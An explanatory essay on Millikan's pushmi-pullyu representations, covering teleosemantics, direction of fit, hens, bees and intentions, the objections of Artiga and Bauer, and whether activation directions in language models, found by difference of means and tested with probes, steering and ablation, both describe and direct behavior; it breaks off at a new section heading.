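# Pushmi-pullyu representations and evaluative features that both describe and direct behavior

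## Describing, directing, and directions in a neural network

A pushmi-pullyu representation both describes how things are and directs what to do. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, took the name from a two-headed animal in Hugh Lofting's Doctor Dolittle stories. She argued that such representations are more primitive than those that only describe or only direct. Emotions look like natural candidates, since fear seems both to register danger and to motivate escape. Some internal states of large language models also look like candidates, because they vary with the kind of situation and affect what the model writes next. Whether the resemblance is more than superficial depends on what "describe" and "direct" mean, and on what researchers measure inside a model.

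### One list, two uses

The distinction between describing and directing goes back to an example in the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957), in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists include butter but the basket contains margarine, the shopper has bought the wrong thing and corrects his mistake by changing what is in the basket, while the detective has written the wrong thing and corrects his list. The usual name for this difference today is "direction of fit", according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998).

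Millikan gives the example of a list that can serve as an inventory or as a shopping list. She calls the first use descriptive and the second directive. Descriptive content is what a representation presents as being the case, and it can be true or false. Directive content is what the user of a representation is to do or bring about, and it can be satisfied or unsatisfied. The standard examples are beliefs for descriptive content and desires for directive content. A desire for rain tomorrow is unsatisfied, rather than false, if the day turns out dry.

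Someone who finds a grocery list on the pavement can't tell from the words alone whether it is a record or a set of instructions. That depends on what the list is for, which one can ask the person who wrote it. Nobody wrote the signals in an animal's brain, so a theory that covers them must explain what they are for without appealing to anyone's intentions.

### Function and error

Millikan's account is based on proper function. The proper function of a type of thing is the effect that explains why that type has persisted or multiplied. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why hearts still exist.

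A thing can have a proper function that it rarely performs. The eyeblink reflex goes off whenever an object comes too close to the eye, and most of the time it achieves nothing. Millikan argues that its function is still to keep foreign matter out, because the reflex survived thanks to the occasional blinks that did so. A thing can even have a function it cannot perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still its function, which is why it makes sense to call the gland damaged.

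This gap between function and performance makes misrepresentation possible. A theory of meaning needs the gap, as the problem with a cruder theory shows. On the cruder theory, a representation means whatever causes it. Cats usually cause Joan's belief that a cat is nearby, but one day a small fox causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the crude theory cannot count this as a mistake. Because the fox is now among the causes, the belief must mean "a cat or a small fox is nearby", which is true. The same reasoning would make every mistaken belief true. If meaning depends on function instead, a representation can fail at its job, just as a blink can, and still keep its meaning.

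Teleosemantics is a family of theories that derive a representation's meaning from the functions of the mechanisms that make or use it. The mechanism that makes a representation is its producer, and the one that uses it is its consumer. These can be separate animals, as when one beaver slaps its tail on the water and the others dive for cover. They can also be parts of one animal. A frog's visual system produces a signal when something small, dark and moving comes into view, and the frog's motor system consumes the signal by shooting out the tongue.

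In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) gives a rule for determining what a representation in such an arrangement represents. Suppose a consumer responds to a representation R with behavior B, and the consumer's biological purpose is to achieve an end E. Then R represents the condition C under which B will achieve E. For example, vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they look up when they hear the eagle call. Looking up helps a monkey survive when an eagle is nearby, so the call means "eagle".

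Papineau then supposes, without claiming that real vervets behave this way, that the monkeys give the call so readily that clouds and airplanes set off most of the alarms. The call would still mean "eagle", because the benefits that keep it in use come only from the occasions when it is true. A good alarm may well be wrong most of the time, since looking up needlessly does little harm and missing an eagle can be fatal.

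The recipe leaves open some disputes about what a state represents. On Millikan's theory, the frog's signal means that frog food is present, because the tongue-strike needs food to succeed. Other theorists prefer a content closer to what the eye responds to, such as "small, dark, moving thing". Similarly, a state inside a language model that responds to requests for bomb recipes might represent harmfulness, or only a certain kind of wording.

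The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports proposals on which functions can come from learning, conditioning or the selective retention of neural connections, as well as from evolution. Without such a proposal, teleosemantics would explain little about artificial networks, which have no biological ancestors.

### Evaluative content

Evaluative content presents something as good or bad in some respect, for instance as dangerous, harmful or offensive. "There is a snake" and "there is danger" both have descriptive content, because each is true or false, but only the second also has evaluative content. The first can be true when the second is false, for instance if the snake is behind thick glass. Massin (2021), in *The reactive theory of emotions*, gives the example of a tiger, for which being dangerous is an evaluative property but having sharp teeth is not.

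The word "descriptive" is ambiguous here. Many philosophers use it to mean the opposite of "evaluative". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, for example, classes "red" and "cat" as descriptive and "good" and "bad" as evaluative. Millikan uses the word for a direction of fit, so in her sense a representation of danger can be both descriptive and evaluative.

Evaluative content also differs from directive content. "Turn left" directs without calling anything good or bad, and someone can think a film dreadful long after there is anything to do about it. The encyclopedia entry *Evaluative vs. Deontic Concepts* draws a similar distinction between concepts such as *good* and concepts such as *ought*. Still, it would be odd to say that a creature registers danger if doing so had never affected its behavior. Philosophers disagree about how closely evaluation and direction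 are connected, and some doubt that the evaluation belongs in the content at all. On the attitudinal theory, which Massin sets out and rejects, to fear a tiger is to take an evaluative attitude toward it, and the fear need not represent the tiger as dangerous.

### Activations and directions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe the route from one to the other. The model first turns each token into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, often thousands of them. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

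new vector = old vector + output of the attention block + output of the feed-forward block

The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, whose value at a particular layer and token is an activation. The model computes its prediction from the final value. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, later layers can use what earlier layers put there. An early layer may therefore relate to a later one somewhat as the frog's eye relates to its tongue, though the architecture alone isn't enough to show that it does.

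An activation with two numbers would be a point on a sheet of paper, and one with four thousand is a point in a four-thousand-dimensional space. A direction is a vector in that space. How far an activation extends along it is a number that researchers read as the strength of some feature, such as how strongly the text suggests danger. Models appear to represent more features than they have neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which is why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Zhang and colleagues explain.

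Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model and for a property of the input. They recommend the philosophers' distinction between a vehicle, the internal item that carries a content, and the content it carries. A direction is a vehicle, and calling it "the danger direction" makes a claim about its content. They leave open whether the direction's relation to inputs or its relation to outputs would make such a claim correct.

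*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a common way to find a direction, called difference of means. Researchers run the model on texts that express a concept and on texts that do not, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other.

Suppose each activation in a toy model is a pair of numbers. Two texts about danger give (4, 5) and (6, 7), with a mean of (5, 6). Two harmless texts give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with a mean of (2, 2). The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing it by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8). The reading of any activation along this direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second.

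| | Activation | Reading along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the danger texts | (5, 6) | 7.8 |
| Mean of the harmless texts | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| A new text | (6, 3) | 6.0 |
| The harmless mean after steering | (5, 6) | 7.8 |
| The new text after ablation | (2.4, −1.8) | 0 |

The method picks up every consistent difference between the two sets of texts, including unwanted ones. If the danger texts are also angrier or longer, the direction will mix danger with anger or length. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* when they extracted emotion vectors, which are directions for single emotions, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They subtracted the average over many emotions, then removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

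The difference-of-means method is crude, but it can be fairly stable. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) computes a direction from each half of a small data set and compares the two with a score on which 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The directions from differences of means scored 0.82. Those from a more elaborate method based on regression scored 0.29, and that method was no better on average at sorting new examples.

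### Probes, steering and ablation

A probe reads a feature off a network's activations without changing them. In the toy model, the probe's reading for the new text is 6.0, which is above the halfway point between the two means, 5.3, so the probe classes the text with the danger texts. This evidence is correlational. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) illustrates the limitation with a model that plays chess, where an internal vector's correlation with the position on the board does not by itself show that the vector influences the move. *Representation Without Control* (2026) likewise cites earlier work in which a direction carried information about a variable without controlling the model's choices.

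In steering, experimenters add a direction to a model's activations while it runs and observe what changes. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless mean turns it into (5, 6), the danger mean, and every later layer then works from the altered vector. Experimenters have used this method to find a refusal direction, which makes a model decline requests when they add it.

Ablation, by contrast, removes a direction to see what is lost. The procedure multiplies the direction by the activation's reading along it and subtracts the result from the activation. For the new text, that means subtracting 6.0 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3.6, 4.8), which leaves (2.4, −1.8). The reading is now zero, and the part of the activation at right angles to the direction is unchanged.

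Steering is used to test whether a direction is enough to produce a behavior, and ablation to test whether the behavior needs it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that both can push activations into regions the model never enters by itself, so the effects need checking across many prompts and against controls. *From Behavior to Mechanism* reports a control in which ablating a random direction changed the wording of 42 out of 50 completions in one test and 44 out of 50 in another, but the behavior under study survived. Ablating the direction found by difference of means removed most, but not all, of that behavior, so the loss was not just the result of disturbing the model.

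We cannot conclude that a direction has descriptive content just because a probe can read it, or directive content just because steering with it changes behavior. Joan's belief would correlate with small foxes if there were enough of them around, but it still would not mean "fox". Many things also cause behavior without directing it. A knock on the knee makes the leg kick, but it does not represent kicking as the thing to do. In Millikan's terms, a directive representation has the function of guiding its consumer toward what it represents, and showing that steering has an effect does not by itself establish that function.

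When researchers find a direction that they can both read and use to steer a network, two questions remain open. Can one direction both describe and direct, in the sense that Millikan's representations do? If it can, does its directing role make its content evaluative, so that the model represents a request as harmful and not merely as a request about poisons?

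## Millikan's argument for representations that do both

### Two accounts of content

Millikan thinks that simpler animals act without beliefs or desires. This departs from a familiar picture of the mind, in which an animal acts by combining beliefs, which supply the facts, with desires, which supply the goals. Her 1995 paper first gives quite different explanations of what makes a representation directive and what makes one descriptive.

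A representation is directive when it has the proper function of guiding its consumer to produce some result, and that result is its content. Millikan compares a directive representation to a blueprint. Desires count as directive because the mechanisms behind them function to form desires that would benefit the creature and then, if circumstances allow, to move it to fulfill them. A desire, like the eyeblink, keeps its function even if it seldom succeeds. This is true even of a desire that can never be fulfilled, such as the desire to square the circle.

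Descriptive content is a condition that must hold for the consumer's response to succeed in the normal way, meaning the way that explains why consumers of that kind exist. Suppose a woman believes there is an umbrella in the hall closet. If she goes to the closet for it on a wet morning, she will stay dry only if the umbrella is there. If she uses the belief to work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella, she will get the right answer, luck aside, only if the umbrella is there. Her uses of the belief vary, but they all depend on the umbrella being in the closet, so that is what she believes, though the belief does not have the function of putting it there.

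Papineau's rule also equates content with a condition for success, but it covers only this descriptive half. Millikan concludes that no representation has content independently of whether it describes or directs. One representation can therefore have two contents at once if its consumer uses it in a way that fits both accounts.

Both accounts rely on proper functions, which depend on a history, but many inner states are new. For example, evolution did not select anyone's ancestors for wanting to climb Mount Everest backward. Millikan answers by comparing these states to a chameleon's colors. A mechanism in the chameleon's skin has the function of matching its color to its surroundings, and each color the mechanism produces has the function of hiding the animal, even if no chameleon has been that color before. A new desire or belief likewise gets its function from the mechanism that produced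 it.

### The hen's call

When a hen finds food she calls, and her chicks come and eat. Millikan assumes that selection has kept the call only because it brings the chicks to the food and so feeds them. If so, the call's directive content, which concerns what the chicks do, is roughly "come here now and eat". But going to the hen feeds a chick only if there is food where she is, so the call also has a different, descriptive content about where the food is, "here's food now".

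The call can be true but unsatisfied, as when the hen has found grain but the chicks stay where they are. If she mistakes wood chips for grain, the call is false, and it is also unsatisfied even if the chicks come promptly, because they find nothing to eat.

The English translations are only approximate. In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, Millikan (2021) asks whether the firing of a frog's fly detector means "There's a fly here now" or "Quick, snap here now", and answers that it means neither. "There's a fly here now" belongs to a language in which one could also say that there is no fly, that there is a cat, or that there was a fish on Tuesday. The frog's detector has no such alternatives. Similarly, the two sentences we use for the hen's call state conditions that Millikan's theory assigns to it, and we shouldn't imagine a chick thinking either of them.

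Millikan also assumes that the call leads directly to action. The chick goes where the hen has called, without first forming a belief that there is food there, retrieving a desire to eat, and inferring that it should go. She considers this reasonable to assume but cites no experiment for it. The assumption matters because if chicks did reason this way, the call might only describe where the food is, and the chick's own hunger would supply the goal.

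### Why it is not a conjunction

Someone might accept all this and still say that the call is just two messages sent together, like "The kettle is on, and please shut the door." A listener can believe the first half of that sentence while ignoring the second.

Millikan replies that an animal can use a pure description or a pure directive only if it can combine the two. The information that there is food by the hen is useless to a chick without a goal, and the goal of eating is useless without information about where food is. Combining them takes practical inference, which is the step from wanting to eat and believing that food is over there to going over there. A creature that cannot take this step can still use the hen's call, which both describes and directs. Representations of this kind are therefore more primitive than the pure forms, and an animal could have them without having either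 pure form.

Millikan adds that evolution often turns a structure with several uses into several specialized ones, so we should expect beliefs and desires to have appeared after PPRs. This makes her ordering plausible, but it isn't evidence about any particular species.

The argument is stronger on which form of representation demands less of an animal than on whether any given signal is undivided. Settling the second question requires looking at how the consumer works, and in the hen's case Millikan assumes the answer. The category may also be too wide. Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* argues that the core claims of teleosemantics, combined with Millikan's claim about PPRs, make every representation a PPR. If so, there would be no purely descriptive or purely directive representations for PPRs to be more primitive than.

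### Bees

Honeybees that have found nectar dance in the hive, and other bees watch the dance and fly out. Shea (2008), in *Varieties of Meaning*, a review of Millikan's 2004 book of the same name, gives an example in which a vertical dance with three waggles sends the watching bees 150 meters toward the sun before they start to search. Selection favored this response because it took bees to nectar. The dance therefore both directs the bees to a spot 150 meters toward the sun and describes that spot as having nectar.

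If the dancer turns the axis of her dance, the nectar location it describes and the flight destination it prescribes both shift with it. No part of the dance represents only one of these. The dance therefore illustrates better than the hen's call how a single vehicle can have both contents.

Shea points out that a successful flight depends on many conditions, and that the theory must explain which of them fixes the dance's content. A bee also needs working wings, for instance, but the dance does not mean that its audience has them.

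*Varieties of Purposive Behavior* considers two bees that dance different dances at the same time. The dances are compatible as descriptions, since there may well be nectar in two places, but they conflict as directions, since no bee can fly to both places at once.

Millikan properly argues that the dance, as a signal between animals, has both descriptive and directive content. It is less clear what happens inside the watching bee. Millikan mentions evidence, collected by the psychologist Charles Gallistel in 1990, that a bee has a mental map of its surroundings and that the dance first makes it mark the nectar on this map. She replies that if the bee uses the mark only to fly there and collect nectar, then the mark is a PPR, and so is the dance that produces it.

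Millikan reports in a footnote that a bee ignores a dance that places nectar where the bee has learned there is a large body of water. This is a problem for this reply because the bee appears to check the dance against stored information before acting, which looks something like the inference that PPRs were meant to do without. Millikan could answer that the memory of water merely blocks the response, but she does not discuss the point.

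Scientists have also debated for decades whether insects have such maps, even though the competing groups largely agree about what having one would take (Dhein 2023). Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, reviews what radar tracking and studies of dance-following reveal about the bee's memory of the landscape. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Millikan and Her Critics*, the philosopher Michael Rescorla has used honeybee navigation to evaluate Millikan's account of representation and criticized the idea of states that both inform and motivate.

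### Perception and imitation

The psychologist James Gibson held that animals perceive affordances, which are opportunities for action, such as a gap to pass through or a branch to grasp. Gibson opposed speculating about inner representations, but Millikan builds on his idea by proposing that a percept of one's surroundings both describes their layout and represents ways of moving through them. In *The Origin of Declarative Thought*, she gives the example of walking downstairs, where the perceived shapes and positions of the steps guide the feet without any judgment that the steps are there.

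Millikan argues that the second half of such a percept, which represents what can be done, is directive. There would be no reason to represent a possible action unless the representation sometimes led the animal to perform it, so the representation serves its function only when the animal acts on it. She compares it to desires, which are also useful only because they occasionally bring about their own fulfillment.

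This argument is probably not enough. It shows that perceiving opportunities must sometimes lead to action, but someone walking past a staircase can see that it is climbable without being under any pressure to climb it. A desire, by contrast, inclines a person toward something even when it goes unfulfilled.

Millikan next speculates that early imitation might depend on PPRs that picture what someone else is doing and direct the observer to do the same. She cites certain cells in a monkey's premotor cortex, a brain area involved in preparing movements. These cells fire both when the monkey is about to do something specific with its hands, such as picking up a small piece of food with its fingers, and when it watches another monkey do the same thing. She also cites a report of an infant who imitated facial expressions at the age of forty minutes.

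The cells show that watching and doing share some machinery, but not that their activity during watching has the function of producing a copy of the act. A monkey can watch another eat without reaching for anything. Millikan reports a proposal by the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod that we imagine a movement without making it by inhibiting the normal connections to the motor pathways. This would help here because the directive side would be present all along, even when inhibition prevented the movement.

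### Intentions

Millikan argues that human intentions are "probably" PPRs. An intention is surely directive, since it does its job when the person does what she intended. It also seems that nobody can sincerely intend to do something without believing she will do it. Philosophers who recognize only beliefs and desires have to ask whether the concept of intending includes a belief. Millikan thinks the connection between intending and believing may instead be a fact about the brain.

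Suppose a woman intends to see the dentist at three. Her brain already contains a representation of what she is going to do, and that representation will get her to the dentist. She also needs to take the appointment into account when a friend suggests a late lunch. Millikan argues that it would be wasteful to evolve a second representation for this purpose when the first could also describe the future.

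The facts determine the action in the case of the hen's call, and its descriptive and directive contents differ. In an intention, these contents are the same, and the goal determines how the person represents the future. If a person intends to see the dentist at three, seeing the dentist then is both what she is to do and what she expects to do.

The argument from economy shows that a shared representation would be efficient, but it doesn't show that brains have one. People who plan around their intentions are already reasoning with beliefs and desires, so intentions can't support the claim that PPRs come before inference. At most, they show that PPRs remained useful after purely descriptive and purely directive representations had developed.

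### Norms and the language that conveys them

Some social norms apply to everyone in a society, such as driving on the right or waiting in line. Others come with a role, as when pupils raise their hands and teachers speak freely. Many of these norms help people coordinate. Millikan suggests that we first grasp them through thoughts that don't distinguish what people do from what they are to do. On this view, a teacher who thinks of "what teachers do" is already inclined to do it. This proposal is the most speculative part of the paper, and Millikan seems to expect disbelief, since she says she is "seriously proposing" it as a possible neural mechanism.

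A mechanism of this kind would keep coordinated behavior stable because it would give people matching expectations and conduct. It might also pass on customs that coordinate nothing, which would explain why people follow so many pointless ones. But Millikan offers no evidence to distinguish her mechanism from an ordinary belief about what people do combined with a desire to fit in.

Millikan reasons that if people have thoughts that both describe and direct, language should have ways of conveying them. Her example is telling a child, "We don't eat peas with our fingers." The child, who may be doing so at the time, learns both what people do and what to do. Millikan holds that speakers keep using such sentences because they serve both functions, so both belong to the sentences' conventional meaning. She rejects the alternative view that the sentence only describes and the child infers the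 instruction from the speaker's evident purpose.

English has no special grammatical form for representations that both describe and direct, which Millikan suggests may be why PPRs are so hard to notice. We therefore can't use grammar to confirm that they exist. Orders such as "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp" use the ordinary declarative form, and on her account they give the hearer an intention directly, with no decision in between. A university catalog that announces professors' office hours informs the students and gives the professors an intention.

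She works out one linguistic case in more detail. When the chair says "The meeting is adjourned", Millikan finds two truth conditions and a directive:

- The sentence is true in one respect if the speaker really is the chair and the time is right. The meeting is then adjourned even if the members go on to debate three more motions.
- It is true in another respect only if the proceedings actually end, because it leads people to expect that they will.
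- It directs the members to bring the proceedings to an end.

This explains why the sentence seems to make itself true and yet seems somehow false if everyone keeps talking. If a homeowner with no authority over a road puts up a sign saying that it is legally closed, the sign is false whatever drivers do. The analysis is careful, but it depends on Millikan's view that sentence patterns have proper functions of their own. Shea doubts that words and sentences are under steady enough selection to have such functions. Millikan ends the paper with a more tentative suggestion about evaluative words such as "rude".

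### Flexible versions

A hen's call that always brought the chicks would be a very rigid signal, and most animals are less rigid than that. Danón (2016), in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees*, draws on Millikan's later work to distinguish three varieties of PPR:

| Variety | What the animal does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Responds automatically, always in the same way | Sees food, grabs it |
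| Pushmi-possible-pullyu | Makes one particular response, but only if motivated | Sees prey, chases it only when hungry |
| Pushmi-multiple-pullyu | Makes one of several responses, depending on its needs and the situation | A chimpanzee uses a leaf as a sponge, a napkin or a cushion |

The philosopher Laura Duhau named the "possible" variety. This variety helps with the staircase example because a percept can have a directive side that guides behavior only when the animal has a use for it.

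Flexible responses create a problem for this account, however. If a predator chases prey only when hungry, we could say that it has a belief that prey is nearby and a desire to eat, which is the picture that pushmi-pullyu representations were supposed to replace. Danón addresses this problem for a chimpanzee that predicts what another animal will do. She replies that a belief leaves open what its owner will do, whereas an animal with a pushmi-possible-pullyu representation can only make one particular response or refrain from making it.

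That reply does not apply to the leaf, which the chimpanzee can use in several ways. Danón instead points to limits on how the chimpanzee can recombine its thoughts. It may represent a leaf as usable as a hat and a stone as usable as a hammer, yet be unable to think of the leaf as a hammer. She admits that her proposals about what chimpanzees attribute to one another are speculative and still need to be tested experimentally.

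### How the two sides come apart

In *Varieties of Meaning* (2004), Millikan tries to explain how animals got from undivided representations to beliefs and desires. Her account starts from the claim, quoted in Trakakis's review (also titled *Varieties of Meaning*), that an animal with only PPRs cannot tell whether or when it has reached its goal. Its representations set off the right behavior without representing what that behavior is supposed to achieve. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, a set of university lecture notes, connects this with the repetitive behavior of the *Sphex* wasp. In the usual telling, the wasp leaves its prey at the entrance to its burrow and goes in to look around, and if an experimenter moves the prey a little way off, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again.

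Representing objects apart from any single use is one step toward separating description from direction. Raiskums (2005), in *Philosophy of Lang/Semantics*, summarizes Millikan's view that such representations can be combined in new ways and so serve new purposes. Millikan's evidence includes the brain's two visual pathways, one for identifying objects and one for guiding movement. Many animals also store the layout of places they can't currently see.

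Another step is to represent the goal in the same code as the present state of affairs. An animal that can do this can compare the two and adjust its behavior. It can then search for a route to the goal by mentally combining pieces of past experience, whereas a simpler animal would have to act out each attempt. Raiskums reports that Millikan now contrasts intentions with PPRs because both sides of an intention are in this common code. In 1995 she treated intentions as an unusual kind of PPR.

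The last step, which Millikan thinks only humans have taken, is to collect facts that have no practical use. This requires representations that have a subject and a predicate and can be negated, so that one thought can contradict another. Without contradiction, an animal can find out that it has misidentified something only when its actions fail.

*The Origin of Declarative Thought* draws the line between humans and other animals even more sharply. Millikan writes there that mice neither perceive nor learn that anything is the case, and only learn how to do things. She cites the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who spent years trying to teach a chimpanzee sign language and concluded that apes sign only to get rewards and never to share information. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the hen's call describes something. Perhaps an animal's state can have a truth condition even though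 the animal can't use it as a plain fact, which would fit what Millikan says about the frog.

In *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'The Origin of Declarative Thought'*, Springle objects that animals in a new environment also look for things they may never need. In 1995, Millikan had treated storing information with no immediate use as a mark of pure description, so by that standard an exploring animal may already have gone beyond pushmi-pullyu representations. Springle also asks what role language played in that change. In *Reply to Alison Springle* (2025), Millikan says she is no longer sure of any argument that purely factual thought had to wait for language.

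## Objections to the category and tests for membership

Millikan finds PPRs in hens, bees, staircases, dental appointments and the rules of meetings, so the category may be too wide to exclude anything. Artiga argued this formally in 2014, and Millikan later published a reply. Bauer and Ward have since proposed conditions that would make the category, or its directive half, much narrower.

### Artiga's argument

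Artiga takes the standard claims of teleosemantics as his premises and adds only Millikan's claim about directive content. One of his examples is the red-backed salamander, which can detect the odors of predators, especially garter snakes. The odor produces an internal signal, and another mechanism responds by reducing foraging. Foraging less helps only when a predator is near, since otherwise the salamander misses a chance to eat or mate. The signal therefore represents, roughly, that a predator is nearby.

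So far the signal only describes. On Millikan's account it also directs the salamander to forage less, because that is the effect it has the function of causing. Artiga argues that the same reasoning applies to every representation:

1. A state is a representation if and only if it stands between a producer and a consumer that have the right functions.
2. If a state stands between such a producer and consumer, then (a) some condition explains why the consumer's response normally succeeds, and (b) the state has the function of making the consumer produce some effect.
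3. A state that meets 2a describes that condition.
4. A state that meets 2b directs the consumer to produce that effect.
5. Therefore, every representation both describes and directs.

Each premise is meant to hold necessarily, because teleosemantics is intended as an account of what representation is, like chemistry's account of what water is. The conclusion is therefore that a purely descriptive representation is impossible, a much stronger claim than that nobody has found one.

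This would also undermine what Artiga considers the main reason for believing in PPRs. Some representations, such as orders and desires, seem only to direct. PPRs were supposed to help explain where these came from, as an early stage before describing and directing separated, but they cannot do this if the two can never separate. Artiga compares Millikan's view with a simpler one in which the salamander's signal only describes the predator. He argues that the simpler view is no worse at explaining purely directive representations, so we have no good reason to add directive content to the signal.

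Artiga doesn't decide whether teleosemanticists should give up PPRs or revise the rest of their theory. His argument also doesn't apply to some versions of teleosemantics. Philosophers such as Karen Neander and Fred Dretske derive content from what the producer has the function of detecting, so the consumer's response isn't essential, and they have said little about PPRs.

If Artiga is right, any direction in a neural network that represents something both describes and directs. That would include a refusal direction, if it represents anything, and a direction that represents a text as being in French. Asking whether either one is a PPR would then be the same as asking whether it is a representation.

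Philosophers already apply the term "pushmi-pullyu representation" (PPR) quite broadly to neural networks. Mallory argues in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* that word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, are PPRs whose descriptive contents are facts about the contexts in which words appear. Mallory may well be right, but if the vector for "table" is a PPR, then being a PPR doesn't distinguish a refusal direction from an ordinary word embedding.

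### States that are not tied to one response

Premise 2b is the weakest part of the argument. One might grant that a producer helps its consumer but deny that it makes the consumer do anything in particular. Artiga replies that "helping" here can only mean contributing to the consumer's functions, which are things the consumer does.

A more promising rejoinder, which draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny's distinction between coupled and decoupled representations, is that only states tied to a particular response direct behavior. The salamander's signal is coupled because it leads more or less automatically to less foraging, whereas a person's belief that there is an umbrella in the closet is decoupled because it can contribute to many different actions. Papineau wrote in 2003 that a state no longer devoted to specific routines loses its imperative content and becomes purely informational.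 Millikan made a similar remark in *Varieties of Meaning* about representations of properties that serve no predetermined practical purpose.

A coupled state need not produce its response every time. If a trained rat presses a lever when a light comes on, but only when it is hungry, its representation of the light still seems tied closely enough to lever-pressing to count.

Artiga answers by imagining beavers that respond to a tail slap in different ways. Some hide, some run away, some go to attack the predator, some guard the burrow, and some stop to think. Suppose all these responses helped to keep the signal in use. The slap still means that there is a predator around, because all the responses depend on that condition. To work this out, we first had to identify the responses that mattered for selection. Artiga concludes that even a decoupled representation has the function of producing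 a definite set of effects, so premise 2b still holds. He allows that its directive content may be much less determinate than a coupled representation's.

He adds that the restriction to coupled states would not save the explanation of pure directives. Any state that directs a response also depends on some condition for the response to succeed, so by premise 3 it describes that condition too. For example, if hunger directs an animal to eat, and eating normally helps because the body is short of food, then hunger also describes the body as short of food. This is plausible for hunger but much less so for a desire to climb Everest backward.

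Artiga's answer about the beavers doesn't seem strong enough, because a set of effects is not yet an instruction. The belief about the umbrella might lead someone to fetch it, lend it, leave it where it is, or conclude that Susan has returned it. An instruction to do one or another of these would be almost impossible to disobey, but directive content is supposed to be able to go unsatisfied. And the person's desires, not the belief, determine which of these she does.

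A defender of pushmi-pullyu representations (PPRs) needs a property that separates them from other representations. Artiga sets two requirements for such a property. It must not depend on an observer's interests, and it must explain why PPRs differ in content from other representations. Two representations can differ in complexity, for example, without differing in content. He doubts that anyone will find such a property, partly because teleosemanticists see a continuum between the simplest signals and human beliefs. Millikan has said that the simplest signals have intentionality, or "aboutness", in the way that zero is a number. She also counts "We don't eat peas with our fingers" as a PPR, so the property can't just be simplicity.

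One possible test is whether some other state supplies the goal. The answer doesn't depend on an observer, and it bears directly on whether a state directs behavior. This test would exclude the belief about the umbrella and include the hen's call, at least if chicks respond to the call as Millikan assumes. Intermediate cases such as the hungry rat are harder, because it's not obvious whether hunger supplies the goal or only switches the response on.

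### Millikan's reply

Millikan published her reply in 2023, in the journal that had carried Artiga's paper. She explains that she answered so late because several new papers and dissertations were treating his paper as definitive. She holds that his conclusions rest on misunderstandings of her position, and that his summary of teleosemantics omits central features of her theory that are incompatible with his argument.

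Artiga's premises leave out a difference between consumers that may be important. According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, a descriptive representation helps its consumer with one of its own tasks, whereas the consumer of a directive representation has the function of making the world match it. The premises require only that the consumer produce some effect, which both kinds of consumer do.

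If the difference is real, premise 4 is too broad. The woman with the umbrella already wants to stay dry, and her belief helps her do so without giving her that goal. A bee dance, by contrast, determines where the bees watching it are to fly. On this reading, the belief only describes, while the dance also directs behavior, so not every representation is a PPR.

This is a reasonable way to resist Artiga, but it means we can no longer conclude that a state directs just because it has effects that selection favored. We also have to find out whether the consumer already had a task, which is hard even with a bee. For a neural network, deciding whether a state directs would go from trivial to rather difficult.

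### Bauer on components that work alone

Bauer (2020) argues that the reasons for believing in pushmi-pullyu representations don't depend on any particular theory of content. The category is meant to explain how organisms adjust their behavior to a changing environment without making inferences. If Millikan's version of teleosemantics can't accommodate such representations, he thinks her theory is at fault.

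Bauer's main contribution is to explain what it means for a PPR not to be a conjunction. In logic, one may infer "A" from "A and B", and "A and B" from "A" together with "B". Bauer holds that a PPR allows neither inference, so an animal can't form one by combining a description with a directive, or separate one into those two parts.

Suppose an organism has a state A/B, where A describes and B directs, and has some way to infer C from A. If it can isolate A and use it to infer C without B, then A is available as a separate premise, and the state is a conjunction rather than a pushmi-pullyu representation (PPR). "Inference" here covers any process that works like a step in reasoning, whether or not the organism has a language.

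The hen's call passes Bauer's test if a chick can only respond by going to the hen. If a chick instead ignored the call because it was full, and came back an hour later to look for food at the same spot, it would be using the description without the directive, and its representation would fail the test.

On Bauer's account, a more sophisticated animal might use a whole PPR as a step in its reasoning, but it can't use the descriptive or directive part alone.

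Bauer thinks this leaves PPRs with a clear role in primitive organisms, which make up most of the living world. He sees little or no role for them elsewhere Millikan finds them, including in signals between complex animals, perceived opportunities for action, and human thought and language. Millikan's dentist example illustrates why. A woman who turns down a late lunch because of her appointment seems to use only the descriptive component as a premise. A bee that ignores a dance pointing to a lake may also be using only the descriptive component.

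Millikan could reply that a single brain state may still both describe and direct in these cases. But that wouldn't satisfy Bauer's test, which concerns what an organism can do with a content, not how many brain states carry it.

Bauer also concludes that PPRs are marginal or borderline representations at best, because they can do without inference. We might then ask whether a simple signal that produces a response is a representation at all, or only a cause.

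### Ward on triggers

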